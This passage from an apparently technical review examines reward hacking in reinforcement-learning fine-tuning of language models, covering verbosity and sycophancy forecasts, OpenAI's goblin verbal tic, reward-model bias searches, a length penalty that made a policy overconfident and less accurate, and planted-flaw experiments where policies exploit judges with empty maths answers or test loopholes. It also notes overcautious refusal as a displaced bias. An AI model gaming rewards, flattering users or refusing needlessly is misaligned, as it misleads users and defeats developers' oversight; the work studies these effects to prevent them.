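|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
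| Qwen3-4B, original reward | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited reward | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited reward | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

With 100 prompts, each percentage point is a single answer. Qwen's increase from 53 to 74 verbose answers is unlikely to be due to chance, but Llama's increase from 66 to 70 could easily be. Both policies were trained against the same reward model, so the reward alone doesn't explain the difference. Llama was more verbose at the start and may have had less room to change.

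The evidence on sycophancy is weaker. Across both policies, sycophantic answers rose from 12 out of 200 before training to 19 with the original reward, but that increase could be due to chance. There were 7 with the edited reward. These counts are better evidence that the edit reduced sycophancy than that the original reward increased it.

Liu and colleagues chose the edits before they trained the policies, as a forecast requires. But Claude looked only for verbosity, sycophancy and unsupported confidence, which all correspond to attributes on the original list. Any other exploit the policies learned would have shown up in this evaluation only if it lowered quality.

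### The goblins in ChatGPT

One exploit that nobody had predicted appeared in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began filling their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

OpenAI first clearly noticed the pattern in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but "goblin" was still too rare to seem alarming.

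With GPT-5.4, the increase was larger, and a second investigation found that goblin mentions were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Its prompt asked for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the mentions were about 78 times as frequent in its responses as in all the others.

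OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to give higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

The compared outputs could differ in many ways besides mentioning goblins, so they were not counterfactual pairs. A playful answer is probably more likely to mention a goblin, and it also fits the personality better. Goblins might therefore have increased because the reward favoured playfulness in general, rather than goblins themselves. A tester could distinguish the two explanations by replacing "goblin" with another playful word, leaving the rest of the answer unchanged, and comparing the scores.

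The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, even though the Nerdy reward applied only with it. As creature words became more common with the prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if mentions rose from 100 to 500 per million answers with the prompt, they might rise from 2 to 10 per million without it, so most goblins would still appear in Nerdy responses.

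A policy's shared parameters can spread a habit in this way, as in the earlier orange kitchens example. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Some of the playful outputs that earned high rewards mentioned goblins, and developers reused model outputs in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The model then mentioned goblins even more often. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Investigators identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

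OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress these mentions.

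### Would an earlier audit have looked for goblins?

OpenAI ran its audit after the habit had spread. A developer could have made the same comparison before training with the Nerdy reward, but only if they had thought to check the word "goblin". Neither the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested nor the seven in BiasReducer would have suggested it. The Nerdy prompt was a better clue, but its word "playful" could just as easily have suggested puns or jokes about physics.

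To avoid guessing which words to test, a program could compare the scores of ordinary answers with and without each word. But with 50,000 words and a 1% threshold for statistical significance, about 500 would pass by chance. Rare words also need a lot of data. If "goblin" appears in one answer in 10,000, finding 100 examples takes about a million answers. The reward probably also favoured many playful words that never became a habit, so the results might have included "goblin" without showing that it mattered more than the others.

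*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a more selective search. A language model reads sampled answers with their scores and proposes features that might explain the differences in score. The program tests each proposal on counterfactual pairs, keeps the most promising and prompts the model for variations. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average score but a second language model judges the answer to be better without it.

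The researchers searched 20 topics for biases in a leading reward model from the developer Skywork. They found 17 candidates, of which 10 held up on new prompts. The most surprising was a preference for three spaces between words, which the search reached in four steps:

| Feature | Average change in score | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
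| Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Three spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The search began with spelling errors because one of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo. Without that typo, the program might never have tried extra spaces. Similarly, OpenAI's first check included "goblin" because a researcher happened to have seen the word a few times.

The method also found that the reward model had a more serious bias, favouring unsourced quotations from officials in answers about events that had never happened. Wang and colleagues then wrote and tested a broader feature, subtly false details about the event. These details raised the score by an average of 2.52 points, although the judge preferred answers with them only 16% of the time. A tester may therefore need to generalise from what the method finds.

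Such a search could still miss goblins. If one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, a sample of 500 has about a 39% chance of containing any. Even if one appeared, the judge might not penalize it, since OpenAI describes a single "little goblin" as harmless or even charming. The fault is repetition across thousands of answers, which comparing two answers at a time can't reveal.

Summarising the whole reward model can instead miss rare features. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, published by OpenAI, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write grading instructions that reproduce a reward model's choices. For a reward model based on ordinary users' preferences, the instructions led to the same choice about 76% of the time. They showed that it favoured a confident tone, answers that accepted the user's premise, and concrete results even if they contained minor errors.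 But the instructions are chosen to improve overall agreement, and a word found in one answer in several thousand has almost no effect on that.

An audit that found the critic's preference for goblins would have let a developer predict more goblins in Nerdy responses but not the increase elsewhere, because the linear forecast applies only to prompts where the critic supplies the reward. To predict the spread, the developer would also need to measure how training on one kind of prompt changes answers to another, and know which outputs would later become fine-tuning data.

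To narrow the search, a developer could train the policy briefly, list the words and phrases whose frequency has grown fastest, and test those with counterfactual pairs. Comparing answers with and without the personality prompt would also show whether a habit had begun to spread.

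## A length penalty that made a language model overconfident

Developers who find a bias in a reward model usually try to remove it, as the BiasReducer edits did for verbosity. But removing one bias can make another more influential, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. In May 2026 they reported that a penalty on long answers had made a language model more confident and less accurate.

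### Training with three penalty strengths

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. The frozen critic was the Skywork reward model in which Wang and colleagues had found a preference for triple spaces. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from its score $r$:

$$\tilde r = r - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 8$, an answer of 200 tokens loses 16 points. They trained four policies at each of the strengths 0, 4 and 8, starting from different random seeds. Each of the 12 runs lasted 600 steps, with a KL penalty of strength 0.02.

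They then tested the policies on questions from outside the training data. Some were multiple-choice, and others were open factual questions for which the policy had to give an answer and the probability that it was right.

| | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
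| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Confidence minus accuracy, in points | 25 | 24 | 30 | 43 |

Answers became shorter, as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. On open questions, however, the gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy grew by 19 points, with 15 from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. Training without the penalty hardly changed confidence or accuracy on these questions, so the penalty caused both changes.

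The size of the effect is uncertain. At $\lambda = 8$, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy on open questions runs from 29% to 52%. The experiment also covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the penalised policies refused more questions, although they think this is unlikely.

The weaker penalty, $\lambda = 4$, kept the average length near its starting value, so it roughly cancelled the lengthening that training would otherwise have caused. Its side effects were too small to separate clearly from chance. The stronger penalty did clear harm, and it made answers shorter than they had been before training.

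### How removing one preference can strengthen another

The linear forecast $\Delta\phi = Sg/\beta$, derived earlier, shows how this can happen. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose length and confidence each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.5, because long answers often contain more hedging. The critic puts a weight of 1 on length and 0.6 on confidence, and $\beta = 0.5$. The forecast is then

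$$\frac{1}{0.5}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.4\\ 0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

Length rises by 1.4 standard deviations and confidence by 0.2. The next table shows the effect of changing only the weight on length.

| Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
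| 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| −0.4 | 0.6 | −1.4 | 1.6 |

With the original critic, the reward for confidence pushes confidence up by 1.2, but the reward for length pushes it down by 1.0, because longer answers hedge more. Setting the weight on length to zero removes the downward push. The critic's weight on confidence never changes, so a tester comparing the critic's weights before and after the repair would find only the change the developer intended. The last row resembles the stronger penalty in the experiment, which more than cancelled the preference for length.

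This explanation relies on two effects that researchers had measured in other models before the experiment. Language models sometimes write longer answers when they are uncertain, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models tend to prefer confident wording. But Lamparth and colleagues measured neither effect in their own policy and reward model, and they recorded no forecast. The explanation is therefore plausible but untested, and it doesn't account for the fall in accuracy. A forecaster would have to include accuracy as a third feature.

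The formula also greatly overestimates how much the penalty shortens answers, so in this experiment it can at best predict the directions of changes. At $\lambda = 8$, the penalty is 0.08 points per token. Even if the lengths of answers to the same prompt had a standard deviation of only 10 tokens, the formula would predict a reduction of $100 \times 0.08/0.02 = 400$ tokens, about twice the length of an average answer. The actual difference was 34 tokens, probably because 600 steps are far too few to reach the optimum.

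Sycophancy shows that even the direction of a length penalty's effect can be hard to predict. The penalty did not significantly change how often the trained policies switched to wrong answers when users questioned correct ones. They switched 58% of the time without the penalty, 65% with the weaker penalty and 60% with the stronger one. A forecaster might have expected an increase, because Lamparth and colleagues found a link between sycophancy and shorter answers. They analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. But endorsing someone's behaviour is different from giving in to doubt, so a correlation measured for one may not apply to the other.

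### Four repairs that look identical in an audit

Testers usually measure a reward model on a fixed set of answers, called the audit distribution. But training depends on the answers the policy produces as it learns, called the policy-induced distribution. Lamparth and colleagues proved that, because these distributions differ, an audit can fail to distinguish a good repair from a bad one.

They compare a policy trained on the repaired critic with one trained on the original. The repair succeeds if true quality rises and no other unwanted feature changes. It displaces the bias if another unwanted feature changes and quality doesn't rise. It overcorrects if quality falls while the other unwanted features stay the same. The result is mixed if quality rises but another unwanted feature also changes.

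Three features are enough for the proof, and they can stand for length, confidence and true quality. The critic's score is their sum, and the repair subtracts length. In the audit distribution, the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Four starting policies differ only in how length correlates with the other two features. If $\rho$ is the correlation between length and another feature, the repair changes that feature by $-\rho/\beta$. The table uses $\beta = 0.5$.

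| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.0 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 | Mixed |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | +1.0 | −0.4 | Displaced bias |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | Overcorrection |

The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 for confidence where the table has −0.5, so confidence falls in the proof instead of rising. The argument holds either way, because the definitions count any change in an unwanted feature, even a decrease. Under this strict standard, a repair that made answers both shorter and less sycophantic would not count as a clean success.

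The tester has the same audit answers, original and repaired scores, and features in all four cases. Any benchmark computed from them must therefore give the same result in each case, although the outcomes differ. Knowing the true quality of every audit answer doesn't help, because those values are also identical across the cases. Adding more features or kinds of score doesn't help either.

### What the proof assumes and leaves open

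The proof assumes that training reaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, and that the audit answers don't come from the starting policy. The second assumption fits most reward-model benchmarks, which use fixed answers. Lamparth and colleagues chose linear scores and Gaussian features to keep the calculation simple. The proof shows that such cases exist, but it doesn't show that every audit fails.

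Audit scores can still be useful on average. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. Benchmark accuracy correlated with policy performance at 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 after reinforcement learning. A developer could use such a benchmark to discard poor reward models, but not to check whether a particular repair worked.

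The result also doesn't apply if the tester audits answers from the starting policy and knows $\beta$. The tester can then weight each answer in proportion to $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$, where $\tilde r$ is the repaired score, and estimate what the trained policy would produce. The estimate is poor if training moves the policy far from the starting policy. In the earlier example with features A and B, 100,000 reweighted answers would be about as informative as five answers from the trained policy.

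For smaller shifts, a tester can use the linear forecast. Samples from each starting policy would reveal the correlations, and the formula would predict the correct outcome in all four cases above without any training. The proof therefore rules out certifying a repair from the critic and a fixed set of answers alone, but it doesn't rule out a forecast that also uses measurements of the generator.

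### Checking the policies that training produces

Lamparth and colleagues also proved that a tester can distinguish the outcomes by measuring the average of each unwanted feature and the average true quality, both for the policy trained on the original critic and for the one trained on the repaired critic. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which use these averages. In practice, nobody has a perfect measure of true quality. The test also covers only the features on the tester's list, so a repair can pass even if it displaced the bias onto a feature that nobody measured.

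Whether a developer notices a loss in quality depends heavily on the measure they choose. In the length experiment, a developer who had checked only multiple-choice questions would have found no loss.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend the trial runs described earlier, with at least two starting policies. They also recommend reporting the standard deviation of the critic's scores before and after the repair, because a change in scale acts like a change in $\beta$. If quality falls, the developer should try weaker versions of the repair. If one improves quality, the full repair was too strong. If none does, the repair has probably removed something useful. Length, for example, is sometimes a sign of a complete answer.

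### Two published repairs on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues then tested two existing fixes for length bias. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) fits a smooth curve to scores against length, then subtracts the curve from the scores. Fein and colleagues, who include Lamparth, remove a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal features.

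For each prompt, a small language model wrote 64 answers, and the researchers used each reward model to choose the best. When they pooled answers to all the prompts in a set of general instructions, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 after calibration. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

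An invented example shows how the two can differ. An easy question has answers of 50 and 100 words, which score 6 and 4. A hard question has answers of 450 and 500 words, which score 6.25 and 4.25. Across all four answers, the correlation between length and score is zero, yet the shorter answer scores higher on both questions.

The table gives the correlations within prompts. The length-adjusted win rate is how often an automatic judge preferred the repaired model's choices to the original model's, so 50% means no difference.

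| Reward model | Original correlation | After calibration | After removing the direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen, 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen, 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
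| Skywork Qwen, 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration gave three of the reward models a new preference for short answers. Removing the direction worked better on the whole, but it gave the Allen model the worst win rate in the table, even though it almost eliminated that model's length correlation. Conversely, calibration left the smallest Skywork model with the strongest length correlation, yet the answers it chose still improved slightly. Measuring length bias within prompts is therefore better than pooling, but it doesn't reliably predict whether the chosen answers will be better.

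Most of the differences in win rate are small, and best-of-64 is only a rough substitute for training. Huang and colleagues had got much better results in their own tests, where training on calibrated scores raised length-adjusted win rates by about 7 to 9.5 points. The same repair can evidently help in one setting and have no effect or do some harm in another. Fein and colleagues had also found that a repair fitted on one set of answers can backfire on another. Their length repair raised the Allen model's correlation between score and length from 0.369 to 0.441 on a benchmark outside the fitting data.

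### A survey of 30 repairs

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published fixes for biases in preference learning and found that none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed the bias rather than moved it elsewhere.

| Evidence about the trained or selected output | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but other unwanted features were not fully tracked | 12 |
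| The repair's effect on quality was not measured or not isolated | 13 |

Two of the five failures appeared only in the new tests by Huang and Fein. The other 25 repairs may well have worked, since a lack of evidence that they did doesn't show that they failed. But none of the 30 works measured how confident the trained policy's answers were, although confidence is one of the features a length penalty is most likely to affect.

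A displaced bias may take a form other than overconfidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier work by Miao and colleagues, who used the same kind of length penalty on three other language models with a different reward model. The remaining exploit was overcautious refusal. Miao and colleagues did not compare refusals with those of an unpenalised policy, so the penalty may not have caused them. Still, a developer who had read only about overconfidence might not have looked for refusals.

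### How much optimisation can a forecast include?

If a developer has to train a policy to find its exploits, the result is partly an observation, but it can still be used to forecast a longer run or a run with a larger model. *SimHack* (2026) takes this approach to predicting onset, the point at which reward hacking becomes common in a planned run. It uses a few completed runs in the same environment and samples from the planned run's starting policy. It argues that the starting policy alone is not enough, because other parts of the training setup also affect onset.

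Some exploits hardly exist before training. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes language models trained on maths questions in which the answer's position offered a shortcut. The models learned to choose option A, and the habit carried over to questions with shuffled answers. Bias in the starting models did not fully explain the habit, and its timing and strength varied widely between models.

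Other changes can be calculated exactly without a trial run. *Wrong the Same Way* proves that if an honest solution and an exploit earn the same reward for a prompt, the optimal policy under a KL penalty produces them in the same ratio as the starting policy did. For example, again with invented numbers, the starting policy might solve one prompt honestly 50% of the time and exploit the critic 5% of the time. On a harder prompt, it does each 1% of the time. Before training, exploits make up 6 of every 57 rewarded answers across the two prompts, or about 11%. After strong training, almost every answer earns the reward, and exploits make up 9% of answers to the first prompt and 50% of answers to the second, or about 30% overall. A developer could predict this increase from the starting policy's answers, but only after recognising the exploit in them.

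Best-of-N lies between these approaches. It leaves the policy unchanged, so it can't show how a habit spreads to prompts where the critic gives no reward, as the goblins did in ChatGPT. In the length experiment, accuracy fell on factual questions that were not part of training, so best-of-N on the training prompts could have revealed more confident wording but not the drop in accuracy. A short training run could have revealed both.

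A researcher could have forecast the rise in confidence even earlier, before training, by drawing several answers per prompt from the Llama model, measuring how length and confidence vary together, and estimating the reward model's weight on each. The formula would then have given a predicted direction for each penalty strength, which the 12 runs could have tested.

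## Planted flaws: which ones training exploits, and when

In most of the cases so far, researchers noticed a fault in a generator's output and then looked for its cause in the critic. In a planted-flaw experiment, they instead add a known bias to the critic, train a policy against it, and record whether and how soon the policy exploits the bias. This is the cleanest test of a forecast because the researchers know the blind spot and its size before training starts. They can also keep scoring answers with the unaltered critic to separate real improvement from exploitation. However, a planted flaw can't show whether a tester would have found a natural one, such as the preference for goblins.

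### Four biases in a judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL for such experiments. A language model acts as the judge and scores each answer against a list of criteria. A second judge checks only whether the answer has the planted feature. The policy's reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

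Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main experiments. To check the clean judge, two of the researchers scored a sample of answers themselves. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small language model, trained on questions from VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and HealthBench, which contains medical questions. On each dataset, the researchers planted four biases, one at a time: preferences for particular words, a fixed format, a kindly tone, and self-praise. They set the onset of exploitation at the step where the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had both passed a threshold. Because the thresholds are arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and took the most common result.

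| Planted bias | Onset, VerInstruct | Onset, HealthBench | Instruction-following score | Medical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| None | – | – | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Particular words | 116 | 91 | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Fixed format | 301 | No onset | 27.3 | – |
| Kindly tone | No onset | 68 | – | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Training exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. After the onset, the biased reward typically kept rising while the clean reward levelled off or fell. The last two columns give scores on IFBench, a separate test of instruction-following, and on HealthBench. All six of these policies did worse than the one trained on the same dataset without a bias. On medical questions, the biases for words and tone mostly kept the policy from improving as expected, while self-praise left it well below its starting point. Self-praise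 was the last bias to take hold on both datasets, but it did the most damage.

The bonus was the same in every run, but the onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478, so the size of the critic's bias alone could not have predicted the differences in onset.

Wang and colleagues explain the differences by how often each feature accompanies good answers early in training. They measure this with an odds ratio, the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. For self-praise on VerInstruct the ratio was 0.53, as it would be if 20 of 100 successful answers and 32 of 100 unsuccessful ones contained self-praise. Training for quality would then discourage self-praise at first, and the bonus would have to overcome this. Across the six runs, a lower ratio tended to accompany a later onset, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

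The ratio is less reliable than this suggests. The researchers measured it over the first 60 steps, so it can give an early warning only once training has begun. They also repeated two settings, format on VerInstruct and wording on HealthBench, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1, and report that the relationship held. However, their figures for these settings mostly contradict it. The format bias always took hold much later than the wording bias, so it should have had the lower ratio, but it had the higher one in five of six comparisons across three bonus sizes and two measuring periods.

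A larger bonus made exploitation start earlier, though not in proportion. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1 moved the onset from step 133 to step 70 for wording, but only from step 316 to step 262 for format. The format also spread more slowly after onset, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers at every bonus size, while the favoured words went from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps. This is probably partly because the format is harder to produce. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%.

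### Does rarity prevent exploitation?

Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy never learned to exploit the two remaining biases because it too rarely produced the behaviours they reward. A policy seldom ends an instruction-following task with kindly phrases or forces a complex medical answer into a rigid format, so training has few chances to reinforce these behaviours. This is a hypothesis, since they don't report how often the untrained policy did either.

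*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes a more direct test. The researchers asked Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model, for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded the use of a different word in each training run. Each run had 100 steps, with 128 answers per step.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
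|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

At the start of training, "Tuesday" appeared in about one story every five steps. By step 100 it appeared in 48% of stories, and that share was still rising. The starting rates of the rarest words are rough, because the percentages match only one, two and three appearances in 640 stories. Still, these results suggest that rarity delays exploitation and prevents it only if training ends first. The generator might therefore have learned to exploit tone and format in the two remaining CHERRL settings if training had continued.

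How quickly the policy exploits a flaw also depends on the rest of the reward. In another experiment, Prime Intellect gave the policy up to nine writing rules and secretly rewarded the word "silver". The word appeared in half the answers after 38 steps when the policy earned the visible reward only by obeying every rule, which it almost never did. It took 47 steps when only the easiest rule counted, which the policy already obeyed, and 77 steps when seven rules counted and the policy got credit for each. The hidden reward apparently has the most influence when the policy can't improve much at the real task. Each setting has only one figure, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

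### Naming the first exploit before training

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined rarity and the critic's bias into a single number. Their critics were language models that compare an answer to a maths problem with the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no solution at all. The researchers took 14 known kinds of empty answer and measured two things before training: the share $p$ of the policy's answers that were of each kind, and the rate $a$ at which the judge accepted them. They then calculated

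$$\text{exposure} = N\,p\,a$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per training step, here 256. Exposure is the number of undeserved rewards that a pattern can expect to earn per step at the start. The variance of a rare pattern is almost equal to its frequency, so exposure closely resembles the $Sg$ of the linear forecast.

These judges' flaws occurred naturally, and the researchers instead planted the policy's tendency to exploit them. Of 174,760 answers from the original policy, only 19 belonged to any of the 14 kinds. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on examples that included the empty answers, at rates they chose independently of what the judge accepted. They then trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

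In each of the 12 main runs where a pattern took hold, the first to do so had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only six of these runs and the highest frequency in only two. In five runs, it had neither.

The researchers then recorded predictions before ten further runs and named the first exploit correctly in nine. In six of these runs, they chose two patterns so that exposure ranked them differently from either the acceptance rate or the frequency. The table shows one run for each pair, with the pattern that training exploited first listed first.

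| Pair | Share of answers | Acceptance rate | Exposure | Predicted onset | Actual onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% and 0.6% | 61% and 90% | 3.3 and 1.4 | 82 | 60 |
| 2 | 2.5% and 0.7% | 69% and 86% | 4.3 and 1.5 | 62 | 40 |
| 3 | 1.4% and 1.9% | 90% and 30% | 3.2 and 1.4 | 84 | 60 |

The researchers predicted the onsets by fitting a curve to the main runs, which puts the onset at roughly 280 divided by the exposure. In all nine correct forecasts, the actual onset fell within the predicted range. But these ranges were wide, from step 44 to step 153 for the first row, and the onset came earlier than predicted in all six runs with two patterns.

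The one wrong forecast came from a run in which the researchers had blocked the strongest pattern and predicted that another would take over. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, hardly more often than it accepted the starting policy's answers in general (26%). GRPO reinforces an answer only if it scores above its group's average, so the pattern offered little advantage. A forecaster should therefore compare a critic's score for an exploit with its score for the policy's ordinary answers.

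This also helps explain why exploits took hold only on hard problems. When most answers in a group fail, an accepted exploit stands out and gets a large boost. In these runs, the boost was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In three of the six runs with two patterns, the second pattern later took over, although its exposure before training had been below 1.5. The judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first, so once most outputs in each group used the first, outputs that used the second scored above average. A developer who blocked only the predicted exploit could soon face another.

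The policies without planted tendencies showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Their exposure would have been below 0.03 even if a judge had accepted all their empty answers, and extrapolating the fitted curve to that level gives an onset after about 10,000 steps. The evidence is also limited to one small policy, trained without a KL penalty, and to patterns that earlier researchers had catalogued.

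### How much of a preference reaches the policy

A critic's strong preference can have only a weak effect on the policy. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) measured both in *Behavioral Canaries*, which proposes a way to detect whether a company trains its models on users' private documents. Their method puts a marker in some documents and, when the marker is present, slightly favours answers that contain an odd sequence, such as a random string of capitals. If the company trains on these documents, its model should become more likely to write the sequence when the marker is present.

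On two datasets with markers in 1% of the training examples, the marker raised the reward model's score for answers with the sequence by 0.48 and 0.53 points. In the trained policies, the marker raised the sequence's log-probability by only about 0.08 and 0.12, which makes the sequence about 8% and 13% more likely. Chen and colleagues divide the log-probability increases by the score increases and conclude that 17% to 23% of the preference reached the policy. That range is only a rough guide, because reward points and log-probabilities are different units.

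The researchers consider the loss consistent with the KL penalty, but the penalty was too weak to explain it alone. Its strength was 0.04 in one training method and 0.01 in the other. At the optimum derived earlier, a preference of 0.48 points and a penalty of 0.04 would raise the log-probability by roughly $0.48/0.04 = 12$, not 0.08. The policies were probably far from that optimum, as in the length-penalty experiment. Training used a single pass through the data, and 99% of the examples provided no signal for learning the association. When only 0.1% of the examples had a marker, the effect almost disappeared.

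A similarly small intervention can have a far larger effect. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1 point if the grader accepted it, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly. They set the grader's verdicts on those 12 answers by hand and changed nothing else.

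When the grader accepted all 12, the trained policy refused to name 5% of the former capitals it had known that were not in the training data. When the grader rejected all 12, it refused 90%, though it had not forgotten them. In a related experiment with a stricter judge, blocking the words "I don't know" made the model give the right answer for about 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

The 12 answers made up 1.6% of the training questions, close to the 1% in the marker experiment, and the KL penalty was at least five times as strong. So the strength of the penalty and the amount of planted data don't fully determine how far a preference will spread. One plausible reason for the difference is that a model can produce "I don't know" more easily than a random string.

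How far a policy exploits a flaw also depends on whether it can recognise what the flawed verdicts have in common. Yue and Vance tested a grader that accepted wrong answers at random. On the training questions, it accepted 83% to 85% of the trained policy's wrong answers, which shows that the policy had learned which errors earned a reward. On new questions, it accepted only 35% to 36%, the rate expected by chance. A policy can memorise random flaws, but they give it no rule to apply to new questions, whereas "capitals of former states" does. Llama trained with strict judges applied the rule more widely than the judges did, refusing 62% to 95% of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

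### Simulating a planned run

Exposure can rank exploits within a run, but a developer may also want to know which of several training plans will delay a known exploit longest. *SimHack* addresses this question for coding tasks, using 325 training runs under 33 plans. The critic is a program that runs tests, not a learned model, and the researchers already knew its loopholes and could detect their use. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers exploited a loophole.

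The starting rate of exploitation did not determine the onset. One policy exploited the loophole more often than another before training but took longer to reach the halfway point. Even with the same starting policy, the onset changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem. More answers per problem made the onset earlier, probably because the policy found a rare exploit sooner. Putting easy problems first also tended to make it earlier.

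This is consistent with the results on exposure. Lyu and colleagues compared patterns under the same training settings, where the more frequent of two equally rewarded patterns has an advantage. *SimHack* compares different policies and plans, which differ in how quickly training strengthens a habit.

The simulator ignores the model's billions of parameters. For each problem, it stores only the probabilities that an answer is correct, is an exploit, or is neither. It estimates them from the untrained policy's answers and then repeats three steps:

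1. It draws imaginary answers to the next problems in the plan, using the current probabilities.
2. It compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem.
3. It updates the probabilities for every problem, including those it has not just used.

The update works on the logarithms of the odds. Let $\Delta_t$ be the changes that training has made to these by step $t$. Leaving out a smoothing term, the next values are

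$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1 + \eta A_t)\,\Delta_t + \eta\, b_t$$

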